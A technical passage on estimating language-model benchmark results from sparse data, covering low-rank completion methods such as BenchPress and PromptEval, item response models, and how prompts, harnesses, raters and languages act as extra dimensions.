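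With three unknown numbers per item, ten results are even less adequate. If the ten results were coin tosses, some combination of the three numbers would perfectly separate the passes from the fails about 9% of the time, according to a standard counting formula. Only the bound α would then limit the fitted values. This would happen to about 900 of 10,000 such items, compared with about four if each item had 20 results. These figures are optimistic, because separation is more common when the results follow a real pattern or when most of them are the same.

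Some questions take far fewer runs to answer than filling every cell does. The 1,000 random results for each model estimate its average pass rate over all items and prompts with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, without any low-rank assumption. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* looks only for the best of many methods. Its algorithm chooses each run based on the results so far, using a low-rank fit to estimate the missing ones, and finds the best method with 5–15% of the usual resources.

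Estimating how models differ from one another can also take fewer cells than estimating the items. For an n × m matrix with many more columns than rows, Stephan and Zhu show that about √(n·m) entries are enough to estimate the row patterns better than chance. With 100 models and 100,000 item–prompt pairs, this is about 3,200 entries, or 32 per model. Most columns would then have no entries, so nobody could predict individual cells from these data. The theorem assumes exact entries, so an evaluator with pass/fail results would need more.

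### How many tasks a new model needs

The parameter count also limits predictions for a single new model. *Certifiable Evaluation*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, proves that if the table of scores has rank r, a benchmark with fewer than r tasks can't give any non-trivial guarantee about a model's performance on unseen tasks. The paper is listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

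A model has r unknown capabilities, so fewer than r scores leave at least one combination of them undetermined. If an unseen task depends on that combination, the model's score on it could be almost anything. In the small grid, for instance, model B's results on the items without code do not constrain the estimate of its coding skill.

Karuturi and colleagues assume that each score is the dot product of a capability vector and a task vector, each with r entries, plus noise whose extremes are no more common than a Gaussian's. This describes average scores, not single passes and fails. Their table of 157 models and 86 tasks has an effective rank (r) of eight, so under their theorem at least eight tasks are necessary. Eight may not be enough, because if the tasks test nearly the same mix of capabilities, the guaranteed range for an unseen task is very wide. Karuturi and colleagues halved the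 width of these ranges, compared with a random choice of tasks, by choosing tasks that differ in what they require. The ranges were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, and the actual rate was within 0.8 percentage points of that.

The minimum of r tasks applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible combination of capabilities. If capabilities tend to go together, fewer tasks can still give useful predictions, but those predictions can fail badly for an unusual model. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski also find that the strength of the guarantee matters in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML). They derive near-optimal test plans for performance across several random environments, but prove impossibility results for rule-like capabilities that must hold in the worst case.

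### From thresholds to a sample size

An evaluator cannot use these thresholds to work out how many cells to run for a given accuracy, because the theorems leave out the constants. For example, an evaluator might want a root mean squared error of 0.5 in log-odds on the 1,000 × 10,000 matrix with prompts merged into models, rank three and α = 3. If the constant in Davenport and colleagues' bound is 1, the bound requires about 4.7 billion results, or 470 times the number of cells. If the constant is 0.01, it requires about 470,000, or 4.7% of the cells. The required number grows with the square of the constant, so even a rough guess at the constant does not help in choosing how many cells to run.

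Evaluators can get a more useful number by simulation. They first run a pilot to estimate how widely abilities, difficulties and prompt effects vary. They then generate an artificial latent tensor with the same spread and the planned dimensions, and draw passes and fails for the cells they intend to run. Next, they fit the model to these results and compare its predictions with the true pass probabilities, which are known for every simulated cell, including the empty ones. Repeating this with 1%, 2% and 5% of the cells shows where the error becomes acceptable. Evaluators should record the error separately for new models and for items with few results.

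If the full grid is too large to simulate many times, a smaller one should keep the number of results per item the same. With 1,000 items instead of 10,000, a 1% sample still gives ten results per item and about three per parameter. But each model then has only 100 results, so the simulation overstates the error in the models' abilities.

The simulated grid should also include some weaker structure beyond the assumed rank, and its empty cells should fall where missing results are expected in practice. A simulation in which every assumption holds underestimates the runs needed. The evaluator can test the estimate by hiding some of the pilot's real results and checking whether the fit predicts them as well as it did in the simulation.

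## How few factors benchmark results have, and how well hidden cells are predicted

The number of cells an evaluator must run depends on the rank, which can be learned only from real results. The most detailed evidence comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who concluded from their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that two numbers largely determine a model's scores on all the benchmarks. But their table contains average scores, and low rank in averages doesn't guarantee low rank in individual passes and fails.

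### Where the scores come from

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few prominent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from their release posts, system cards and technical reports. These documents usually also give scores for competing models, so they looked up those models too, and repeated this until no new ones appeared. They then filled gaps from six public leaderboards. Where sources disagreed, they used the release post. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, because near-identical rows or columns would make hidden scores trivially easy to predict.

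Reasoning effort, tools and prompts still differ between sources, and changing the software that runs and grades a test can move a score by more than five points. Scores on small benchmarks are also noisy. The AIME mathematics contest, for example, has 30 problems. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each one, its score on a single run has a standard error of about seven points, so no method could reliably predict that score to within a few points.

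### The evidence for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the rank that best predicts hidden scores. They used Soft-Impute, a standard method that fills the gaps with guesses, finds the closest low-rank table, refills the gaps from that table and repeats the last two steps. Rank two gave the lowest error for both raw scores and their log-odds. They then removed the 17 newest models from the training data and predicted a third of each one's scores from the other two thirds and the older models' scores. Rank two was still best for log-odds, but ranks one to three did about equally well for raw scores.

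They also looked at blocks of the table with no empty cells and measured how much of the variation between models one or two components explain:

| Benchmarks | Models | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are high partly because the blocks are so small. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways. The first two components therefore explain at least 40% of the variation in any block with six models, even one filled with random numbers. In a block with four benchmarks, the minimum is 50%. Blocks this small can't show how many abilities vary across 84 models.

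The test on hidden scores uses far more data, but it measures how many factors improve the predictions, which may be fewer than the number that exist. A real third factor could still make the predictions worse, because each extra factor adds a little over 200 parameters that must be estimated from only 2,604 noisy scores.

Other tables seem to need more factors. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in three tables. Two were enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A table of text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors, needed six, and a table of 118 models and 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards needed eight. The pooled table is the most similar to Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, but some of its eight components may be noise because only 31% of its cells are filled.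 Karuturi and colleagues' table also had an effective rank of eight.

Earlier studies found one to three main factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A strong general factor is unsurprising when a table includes both very weak and very strong models, because the weak ones do badly at nearly everything.

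Ruan and colleagues (2024) used such factors for prediction in their work on observational scaling laws. They summarised each model by a few capability measures, calculated from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, and fitted a separate predictor for each further task. This requires nearly every model to have results on the standard set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the method to their own sparse table, using the eight most widely run benchmarks as the standard set. Its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for their own method.

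In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end, and web search and competition mathematics at the other. The coding end includes older tests such as MBPP+, while the mathematics end includes contests from February 2026, so this factor may partly separate periods of testing rather than kinds of ability.

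### Predicting hidden scores

BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's prediction method, converts each percentage score s to log-odds, log(s/(100 − s)), and rescales every benchmark to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then models each cell as

overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where the u's belong to the model and the v's to the benchmark. The offsets come directly from the averages of the known scores. Alternating least squares estimates the u's and v's, with a penalty on large values, and the method averages the results from ten random starts. Finally it converts the predictions back to percentages. Unlike the pass/fail likelihood, this fit gives a score from 30 problems the same weight as one from thousands.

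The "rank two" of BenchPress refers only to the two products. There is also an offset for each model, so each model has three numbers, and each benchmark has its own average level. The full table of log-odds can therefore have rank four, equivalent to three abilities and a difficulty in the psychometric models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two products because rank two worked best for Soft-Impute, which has no separate offset for each model.

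To test the method, they hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from the rest of the table. They did the same for the other combinations of seven transformations and 12 prediction methods:

| Prediction | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's average, in log-odds | 10.0 |
| Model's average standing across benchmarks, in raw scores | 8.2 |
| Soft-Impute at rank two, in log-odds | 5.1 |
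| BenchPress | 4.6 |

BenchPress has less than half the error of predicting each benchmark's average. Soft-Impute, which also uses factors, is only half a point behind BenchPress, so most of the improvement over a model's average standing alone comes from using factors at all.

The same method had a median error of 2.9 points on both a table built from HELM and one built from Every Eval Ever, the public store of results that Helm and colleagues examined. But guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever, so the method improved on that guess much less on HELM. The error also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own data, it ranged from 4.9 points with no minimum number of scores per row or column to 3.8 with one of the strictest minimums.

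Information from outside the table can improve the predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of five similar models, and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it didn't. The names may have helped it recall published scores, so its advantage could disappear for a model nobody has written about.

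### What the median hides

A median error of 4.6 points means that half the errors are larger, and those could be 6 points or 60. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used medians because a few large misses would dominate the average, but those misses matter to an evaluator who wants to use a prediction instead of running a test. The typical error also varies about 40-fold between models, and it tends to be larger for weaker models and for those that don't reason at length before answering.

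The same error can also matter more at some scores than at others. An error of 4.6 points makes little practical difference at a score of 50%, but if a predicted score of 95% is too high by that much, the true failure rate is 9.6%, nearly twice the predicted 5%.

BenchPress's rankings were also less accurate in important cases than in typical ones. It put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points, but only 84% of the time across all pairs. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top tenth of models included only 72% of the true top tenth, so an evaluator using it to find the most capable models would miss more than a quarter of them.

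Predictions can look much worse under a measure that gives more weight to large errors. Smola used a linear method on an earlier version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, to predict held-out models' scores from five benchmarks. He measured R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, where zero means they do no better than each benchmark's average. R² ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, depending on how he chose the five benchmarks. On MMLU, where every cell is filled, it was about 0.9. The low R² on the sparse table doesn't contradict BenchPress's median error, because the data, the method and the measure all differ, but it shows that predictions from a sparse table can fail badly.

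Smola's results also show why an evaluator shouldn't judge predictions by the accuracy that the fitted model implies. For one choice of five benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76 on the earlier BenchPress table, but the actual R² was −0.09. The benchmarks had too few models in common for the estimated correlations to show reliably which benchmarks were useful.

### Five benchmarks instead of 133

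Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for a small set of benchmarks from which BenchPress could predict the rest. Their best five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), a Codeforces rating (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points. When the search was restricted to cheaper benchmarks, a code-editing test and two mathematics tests replaced three of the five, and the median error was 4.55 points.

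These figures make the predictions look better than they are. Scores on the five chosen benchmarks count as perfect predictions. If all 84 models had all five scores, 420 of the 2,604 errors would be zero, and the reported median would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they used to measure the error. They recommend the set for this version of the table and say the search should be repeated for any other.

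The choice of benchmarks matters less when a table has few factors and no missing entries. On MMLU, Smola's best selection of five subjects reached an R² of 0.92, while five random subjects reached 0.89. Most random sets capture the main differences between models, so an evaluator could choose subjects based on cost.

### From average scores to single outcomes

A benchmark score is an average over items, and averaging can remove most of what distinguishes two models. Suppose each model's log-odds of passing each of 100 items are either 2 or −2, chosen by a separate coin toss. These values have no low-rank pattern, but the models' expected scores are all close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, or 1.2 points with 1,000 items. Anyone who saw only the averages would think the models were nearly identical and predict a 50% chance of passing each item, although the true chance is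 either 88% or 12%.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* contains a real example almost as extreme. The paper covers 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one task, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "yes" for 122 items and "no" for 128. One model, BgGPT, got every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores are 48.8% and 51.2%, but they disagree on all 250 items.

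A Rasch or two-parameter model can't describe this pair, because both rank the AI models in the same order on every item. A multidimensional item response model can, by adding a factor for the tendency to answer "yes". Each AI model would have one number for this tendency, which would raise its log-odds of a correct answer on "yes" items and lower them on "no" items. The two effects nearly cancel in a table of average scores, so the factor almost disappears.

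One such factor probably isn't enough for all the tasks. The paper places models and items on a map, where a model is more likely to pass items closer to it. It then measures how strongly items with the same correct answer cluster together, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). For yes/no items, the value was 0.96. Giving each model one effect per answer, shared across tasks, reduced it to 0.37. Letting the effects differ between tasks reduced it to 0.11, which suggests that a model's preference for "yes" varies from task to task. Each independent preference of this kind can raise the rank.

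Some of these factors depend on how an evaluator scores the answers. In a separate test of 18 models, items clustered more by correct answer when the evaluator compared the probabilities of option labels, such as "(B)", than when it used the same prompt but compared those of the options' full text. Changing the scoring rule can therefore change the latent tensor even when the models and questions stay the same.

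Similar models can disagree by chance, so a disagreement isn't necessarily evidence of another factor. In the same data, a Phi-3 model answered 3,253 items correctly and a DeepSeek model 3,239, but only one of them was right on 2,158 items (37%). Two models with identical pass probabilities would disagree about this often by chance if the probability for each item were either 25% or 75%.

Predicting hidden results is a better test. Using 100 of the models, the paper hid about a tenth of the outcomes, predicted them with and without the two-dimensional map, and repeated this ten times. Even without the map, the predictions used a separate effect for each AI model on each of 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map still improved the predictions every time. The average log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded result, fell from 0.354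 to 0.332. This is like raising the typical probability given to the recorded result from 70.2% to 71.7%. The gain is small, but it shows that items differ in ways that the 107 effects per model don't capture.

Evaluators therefore have to determine the rank of a pass/fail grid with a held-out test on items, rather than from a table of averages. BenchPress's two factors may be enough to predict a benchmark score to within a few points while missing much of the variation between items.

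### Benchmarks that a model has never attempted

When a model has never been tested on a benchmark, BenchPress predicts its score from average scores alone. Helm and colleagues also use the text of the model's past answers, which can reveal similarities between models that don't appear in their scores.

Their method turns every question and answer into a vector, so that similar texts have similar vectors. It then measures how alike two models' answers are, giving more weight to answers to similar questions. The models don't need to have answered any of the same questions. It uses these similarities to place each model in an eight-dimensional space, and predicts a missing score from the scores of the five nearest models that have one.

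Helm and colleagues tested this on 18 HELM tasks and 16 Every Eval Ever tasks. They hid whole model–task cells at random and, when predicting a model's score, left out all other models by the same developer. For comparison, they used low-rank completion on log-odds with offsets, following BenchPress. The table gives the mean absolute error in points out of 100:

| Data | Models | Cells filled | Low-rank completion | Answer embeddings | Combined |
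|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 93 | 50% | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM | 10 | 50% | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM | 10 | 20% | 20.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Every Eval Ever | 45 | 50% | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 50% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever | 10 | 20% | 14.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The answers help most when there are few models, because low-rank completion then has little data to estimate its factors from. With all 93 HELM models, the combined method was better on only nine of the 18 tasks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On Every Eval Ever, it was better on every task even with all 45 models. An evaluator needs stored answers to use the method, but most public leaderboards publish only scores.

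This comparison omits the simplest baseline, the average score on each task, so it doesn't show how much either method adds. Helm and colleagues also measured the error from running a few questions and using the share of marks earned as the estimate. With eight questions per task, the error was 9.2 points on HELM and 8.1 on Every Eval Ever. Predicting an unrun benchmark from many other models was therefore about as accurate as running eight of its questions. Combining those eight questions with the embedding method reduced the errors to 7.3 points on HELM and 5.0 on Every Eval Ever, lower than any error in the table for the same data. Running even a handful of questions is therefore worthwhile when possible.

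*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also uses few items and reports an error of under 7% from 16 of them. How good this is depends on how much the models' scores vary. On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's HELM table, for example, guessing each benchmark's median score came within 4.1 points of the actual score half the time.

Another approach is to train a general method in advance for filling in tables. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with different ranks and patterns of missing entries. Given a new table, the network combines information along each row and column and predicts a full distribution for every empty cell, without further training.

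Saha and colleagues tested MatrixFormer on Smola's tables. They held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each held-out model's scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks and predicted the rest. The table compares MatrixFormer's errors with those of Smola's linear method. Errors are in units of each benchmark's standard deviation across the training models, so predicting the average gives an error of about 1 if the held-out models resemble the training models.

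| Score table | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding models | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Earlier BenchPress table | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer predicted better than the linear method on the two sparse tables but not on the two fuller ones. On the earlier BenchPress table, the linear method was about as inaccurate as predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer did better, but its error of 0.907 was still large. Its lead on the pooled leaderboards depends partly on one group of held-out models that included an extreme score. Without that group, its error was 0.602, compared with 0.637 for the linear method. The comparison leaves out BenchPress's own method, so it doesn't show which method is best for sparse tables.

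### Capabilities that a few factors miss

All these methods assume that a model's results on some tasks help predict its results on others. A capability that varies independently of the rest breaks this assumption. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for such capabilities by finding each benchmark's highest correlation with any other benchmark. The median was 0.97, which suggests that nearly every benchmark has a close substitute.

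But many pairs of benchmarks have only five to 12 models in common, and with so few, high correlations can easily arise by chance. If two unrelated benchmarks share five models and their scores follow normal distributions, the chance of a correlation above 0.97 in either direction is 0.6%. With 131 candidate benchmarks, though, the chance of finding at least one such correlation is about 56%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that a test of professional tasks and a web-search test correlate at 0.99 across five models, and warn that this reflects the choice of models rather than a real relationship.

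The lowest of the best correlations are therefore more informative. A safety suite had the weakest, at 0.62, followed by a test of retrieving details from long conversations, at 0.68. Smola also found that when the selected benchmarks left out a whole group, such as one type of text-embedding task, they predicted that group no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did.

Developers can also create an exception by removing one capability in training. Suppose four of the 133 benchmarks measure hacking skill, and a developer removes that skill from one model without affecting anything else. Only four of the table's 11,172 cells change. If nobody has run those four benchmarks on that model, no method that uses only the table can detect the change, just as nobody could infer model B's coding skill from its other results in the small grid. Even if all four scores were present and an evaluator hid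 them to test the predictions, four large errors would barely change the median error.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a mild case. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. A prediction of about 90% based on the model's other results would be roughly nine points too high, or twice BenchPress's median error, and an evaluator couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary prediction error.

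Running a few items from the test itself would reveal a large drop. A model that still has a 90% chance of passing each item would pass six or fewer out of ten about 1% of the time, while a model whose chance had fallen to 33% would do so 98% of the time. A drop as small as Kimi's is harder to detect. An evaluator would need about 90 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 81% from 90.5% at the 5% significance level.

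## Whether prompt settings work as a third dimension

Low rank in a table of models and items doesn't guarantee low rank once prompt settings become a third dimension. Each pattern in Wang and Li's tensor has one number per setting, so changing the setting can only strengthen, weaken or reverse patterns that all settings share. At rank three, three numbers have to describe a setting's entire effect on every model's result on every item.

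### Three kinds of prompt effect

In the small invented grid, the log-odds under the short prompt equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. The table below shows three possible effects of adding worked examples. Each entry lists a model's gains in log-odds on items 1 to 5.

| Model | Every model gains equally | Only some models gain | Only particular pairs gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 |
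| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rank with both prompts | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A low-rank tensor can fit either an equal gain for every model or a gain for B and D alone, because each adds only one pattern. In the first pattern, every model and every item has the number 1. In the second, the model number is 2 for B and D and 0 for A and C.

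A single product can't represent gains on scattered model-item pairs. If it is nonzero for model A on item 5 and for model B on item 4, it must also be nonzero for A on item 4, where A gains nothing. The table of gains alone has rank four, and the tensor with both prompts has rank five. If 100 models each gained on a different item, the rank would be at least 100.

Some effects that depend on the pairing of model and item are more regular. Suppose access to a calculator raises the log-odds of a pass by the model's skill with tools times the amount of arithmetic in the item. One extra pattern then captures the effect, even if the gain differs for every pair.

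Adding prompts can also raise the rank. If each of 20 prompts helps a different mix of models, the tensor may need 20 patterns for these effects and one more for item difficulty. Treating each model–prompt pair as a separate model brings the rank back to two, because each pair then has its own ability. But this loses the main benefit of a third dimension, predicting how a model will do under a prompt it hasn't been tested with.

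### PromptEval

PromptEval, an early method for predicting results across prompts, avoids the problem by working on one model at a time. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the Rasch model to prompt templates instead of AI models. A template is the fixed text and layout into which an evaluator inserts each question. Each template has one number, so a better template raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item.

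The evaluator runs a small sample of cells, spread evenly over templates and items. PromptEval predicts the rest and combines them with the recorded results to estimate each template's average score. The paper reports a test on MMLU with 15 open models and 100 templates. Using only as many runs as two full templates would take, PromptEval accurately estimated how scores were distributed across all 100. Estimating the median score took the fewest runs, and estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more.

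This success is weaker evidence for predicting single cells, because errors on different items largely cancel in a template's average score.

The same data are also evidence against a prompt effect shared by all models. Within a single MMLU subject, most models' best and worst templates differed by about ten points on average, but which templates were best varied from model to model. A third dimension with one number per template would have missed most of this variation.

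### Wording and reasoning in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording or layout of questions without changing the right answer. For each group of changes, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Paraphrases |
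|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered these models' scores by similar amounts, so one number per change might describe its effect fairly well. But extra symbols hardly affected GPT-5 and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 21 points, while paraphrases mainly affected GPT-5. Among the six open-weight models, a single wording change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

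Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in each model's pass/fail results came from items changing result between wordings. This share was about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. A uniform shift can explain only a small part of it. Suppose a model gets 75% of items right, its results never vary between runs, and a new wording lowers all its log-odds equally, so that accuracy falls by ten points. Only a tenth of the items change result, which accounts for at most about 13% of the variance. Five of the eight models lost less than ten points even from the most harmful group of changes. Most of the variation must therefore come from effects on particular items or from chance differences between runs, which can't be separated because each cell was run only once.

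Prompt effects look much smaller in benchmark averages. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that prompt wording and its interactions accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise found little variance from three types of prompt, even including their interactions with the model. An evaluator may therefore be able to ignore wording when estimating average scores, but has to account for it when filling single cells.

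Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers also has uneven effects. When Romanou and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.5, the reasoning corrected about 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled. A setting that raised the log-odds in every cell would spoil answers only by chance. The gains were small on two of the six benchmarks. Written reasoning reduced the average loss from changes in wording only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. The study ran GPT-5 only at its minimal reasoning level, so it doesn't show whether more effort would make that model less sensitive to wording.

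*ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared strategies for organising a model's reasoning, such as searching over several lines of thought. Much of the variance came from how well each strategy suited particular benchmarks and items.

### Tools and harnesses

An AI agent runs inside a harness, or scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its history and decides when to stop. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work. Among nine of the models, differences between models accounted for 71% of the variance in average scores, differences between harnesses for 11%, and interaction for 17%, meaning some harnesses suited some models better than others.

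Part of that interaction is chance, because each model attempted each task only once under each harness. Yao and colleagues also chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using one harness for all models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points.

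Adding the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, raises the interaction's share to 38%. Qwen scored between 58 and 65 under five harnesses, but only 34.3 under Nanobot and 25.9 under Goose. One extra pattern can represent these low scores once they are in the data, but they can't be predicted from the other results. Without Qwen's Nanobot and Goose results, adding the other models' typical change under Goose to Qwen's average would have given a predicted Goose score of about 61.

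Harness effects can also depend on the task. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Gemma 4 26B's score for finding facts in long patient histories rose from 0.49 under the ZeroClaw harness to 0.77 under Codex. Its scores on clinical calculations were almost the same under both (0.08 and 0.09). Across the study, harnesses and their interactions with models accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores.

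Estimates of how much the harness matters vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software-engineering test on which changing the harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Across the many benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Both results can be true, because a harness that helps on one benchmark may hurt on another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that these opposite effects can cancel in the overall average, and reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark.

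The evidence for specific reversals is often weak. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of four models when a reviewer checked its work, with 93.6% of cases correct. It ranked last, with 82.1%, when it could read the rules only through a search tool. But the test for an overall interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance is a plausible explanation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), worked examples widened Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 only from one task to three.

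*Hidden Measurement Error* gives a firmer estimate from a larger dataset. It reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. After it accounted for the separate effects of model and harness, scores for particular model-harness combinations still varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This variation was enough to make the confidence intervals overlap for all 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

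### Raters and languages as third dimensions

A low-rank tensor has worked well with raters as the third dimension. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of models, items and raters to predict how people would judge AI models' answers without paying for many human ratings. One rater stands for people, and the others are language models with different grading instructions. The method uses ten patterns, each the product of a model's skill, an item's demand for that skill and a rater's sensitivity to it. Its link function is for ordered ratings instead of pass/fail results.

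They fitted the tensor in two stages. First, they used the plentiful automated ratings to estimate the numbers for models, items and automated raters. Then they kept those numbers fixed and used the human ratings to estimate only the human rater's ten sensitivities and the cut-offs between rating levels. The second stage is an ordinary regression, so it needs little data.

They tested the method on one image-generation benchmark and two text benchmarks. It predicted hidden human ratings better than simpler models that used human ratings alone. With only 10% of the human ratings, which on one benchmark meant fewer than one rating per two items, it could still tell models apart within some task categories. It also accurately estimated a model's average human rating when all of that model's human ratings were hidden.

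An evaluator could copy this design for an expensive prompt setting by running cheap settings widely and then estimating a few numbers for the expensive one. But raters are an easier case than prompts, because the people and automated raters in the rater grid judge the same answers and so probably respond to the same qualities. A new prompt or harness changes the answers. The design would fail for a model like Qwen, whose results under most harnesses don't predict its failure under Goose.

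Language is closer to a prompt setting, because translating a question changes the model's input. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested whether item difficulty stays the same after translation. It fitted a separate Rasch model for each language. The data covered 102 AI models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 AI models on 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages.

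If translation shifted every item equally, the items would keep the same order of difficulty in every language. Kendall's W measures how closely the orders agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. It was 0.544 for the mathematics problems, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between two languages. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Rankings of the items by how sharply they separate strong from weak models were even less consistent across languages, with a W of 0.185.

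The paper also compared each translated problem with the English original, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. About 48% of the mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty, and the average shift was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to move a pass probability from 50% to 76%. A three-way model that keeps each item's difficulty the same across languages, like the one in *The Masked Advantage*, would miss these shifts. A few extra patterns might capture what related languages share, but they would help less with Telugu or Swahili. All the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the shifts may differ for frontier models.

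### Settings outside the list

An evaluator can list all the models and items of interest, but not all the prompt settings, because anyone can write another prompt or build another harness. A tensor can't predict results under a new setting until someone has tested that setting. PromptEval partly avoids this problem by estimating a template's number from its text, which could extend to new templates that resemble the old ones. A new harness is much harder to describe in this way.

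Choosing which prompt settings to include is also a matter of judgement. *Hidden Measurement Error* left out a fifth MMLU wording that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off before they gave one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

Settings also combine unpredictably. Four wordings, three levels of reasoning effort and five harnesses give 60 combinations. If their effects added up in log-odds, an evaluator could estimate each effect separately and predict all 60. But when Romanou and colleagues applied two wording changes at once to Qwen3-8B, some pairs reduced accuracy by up to 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the changes also mattered.

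Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has only one setting per model, so predictions from it estimate the scores that public sources would report. Those scores mix the effect of the setting with the model's ability.

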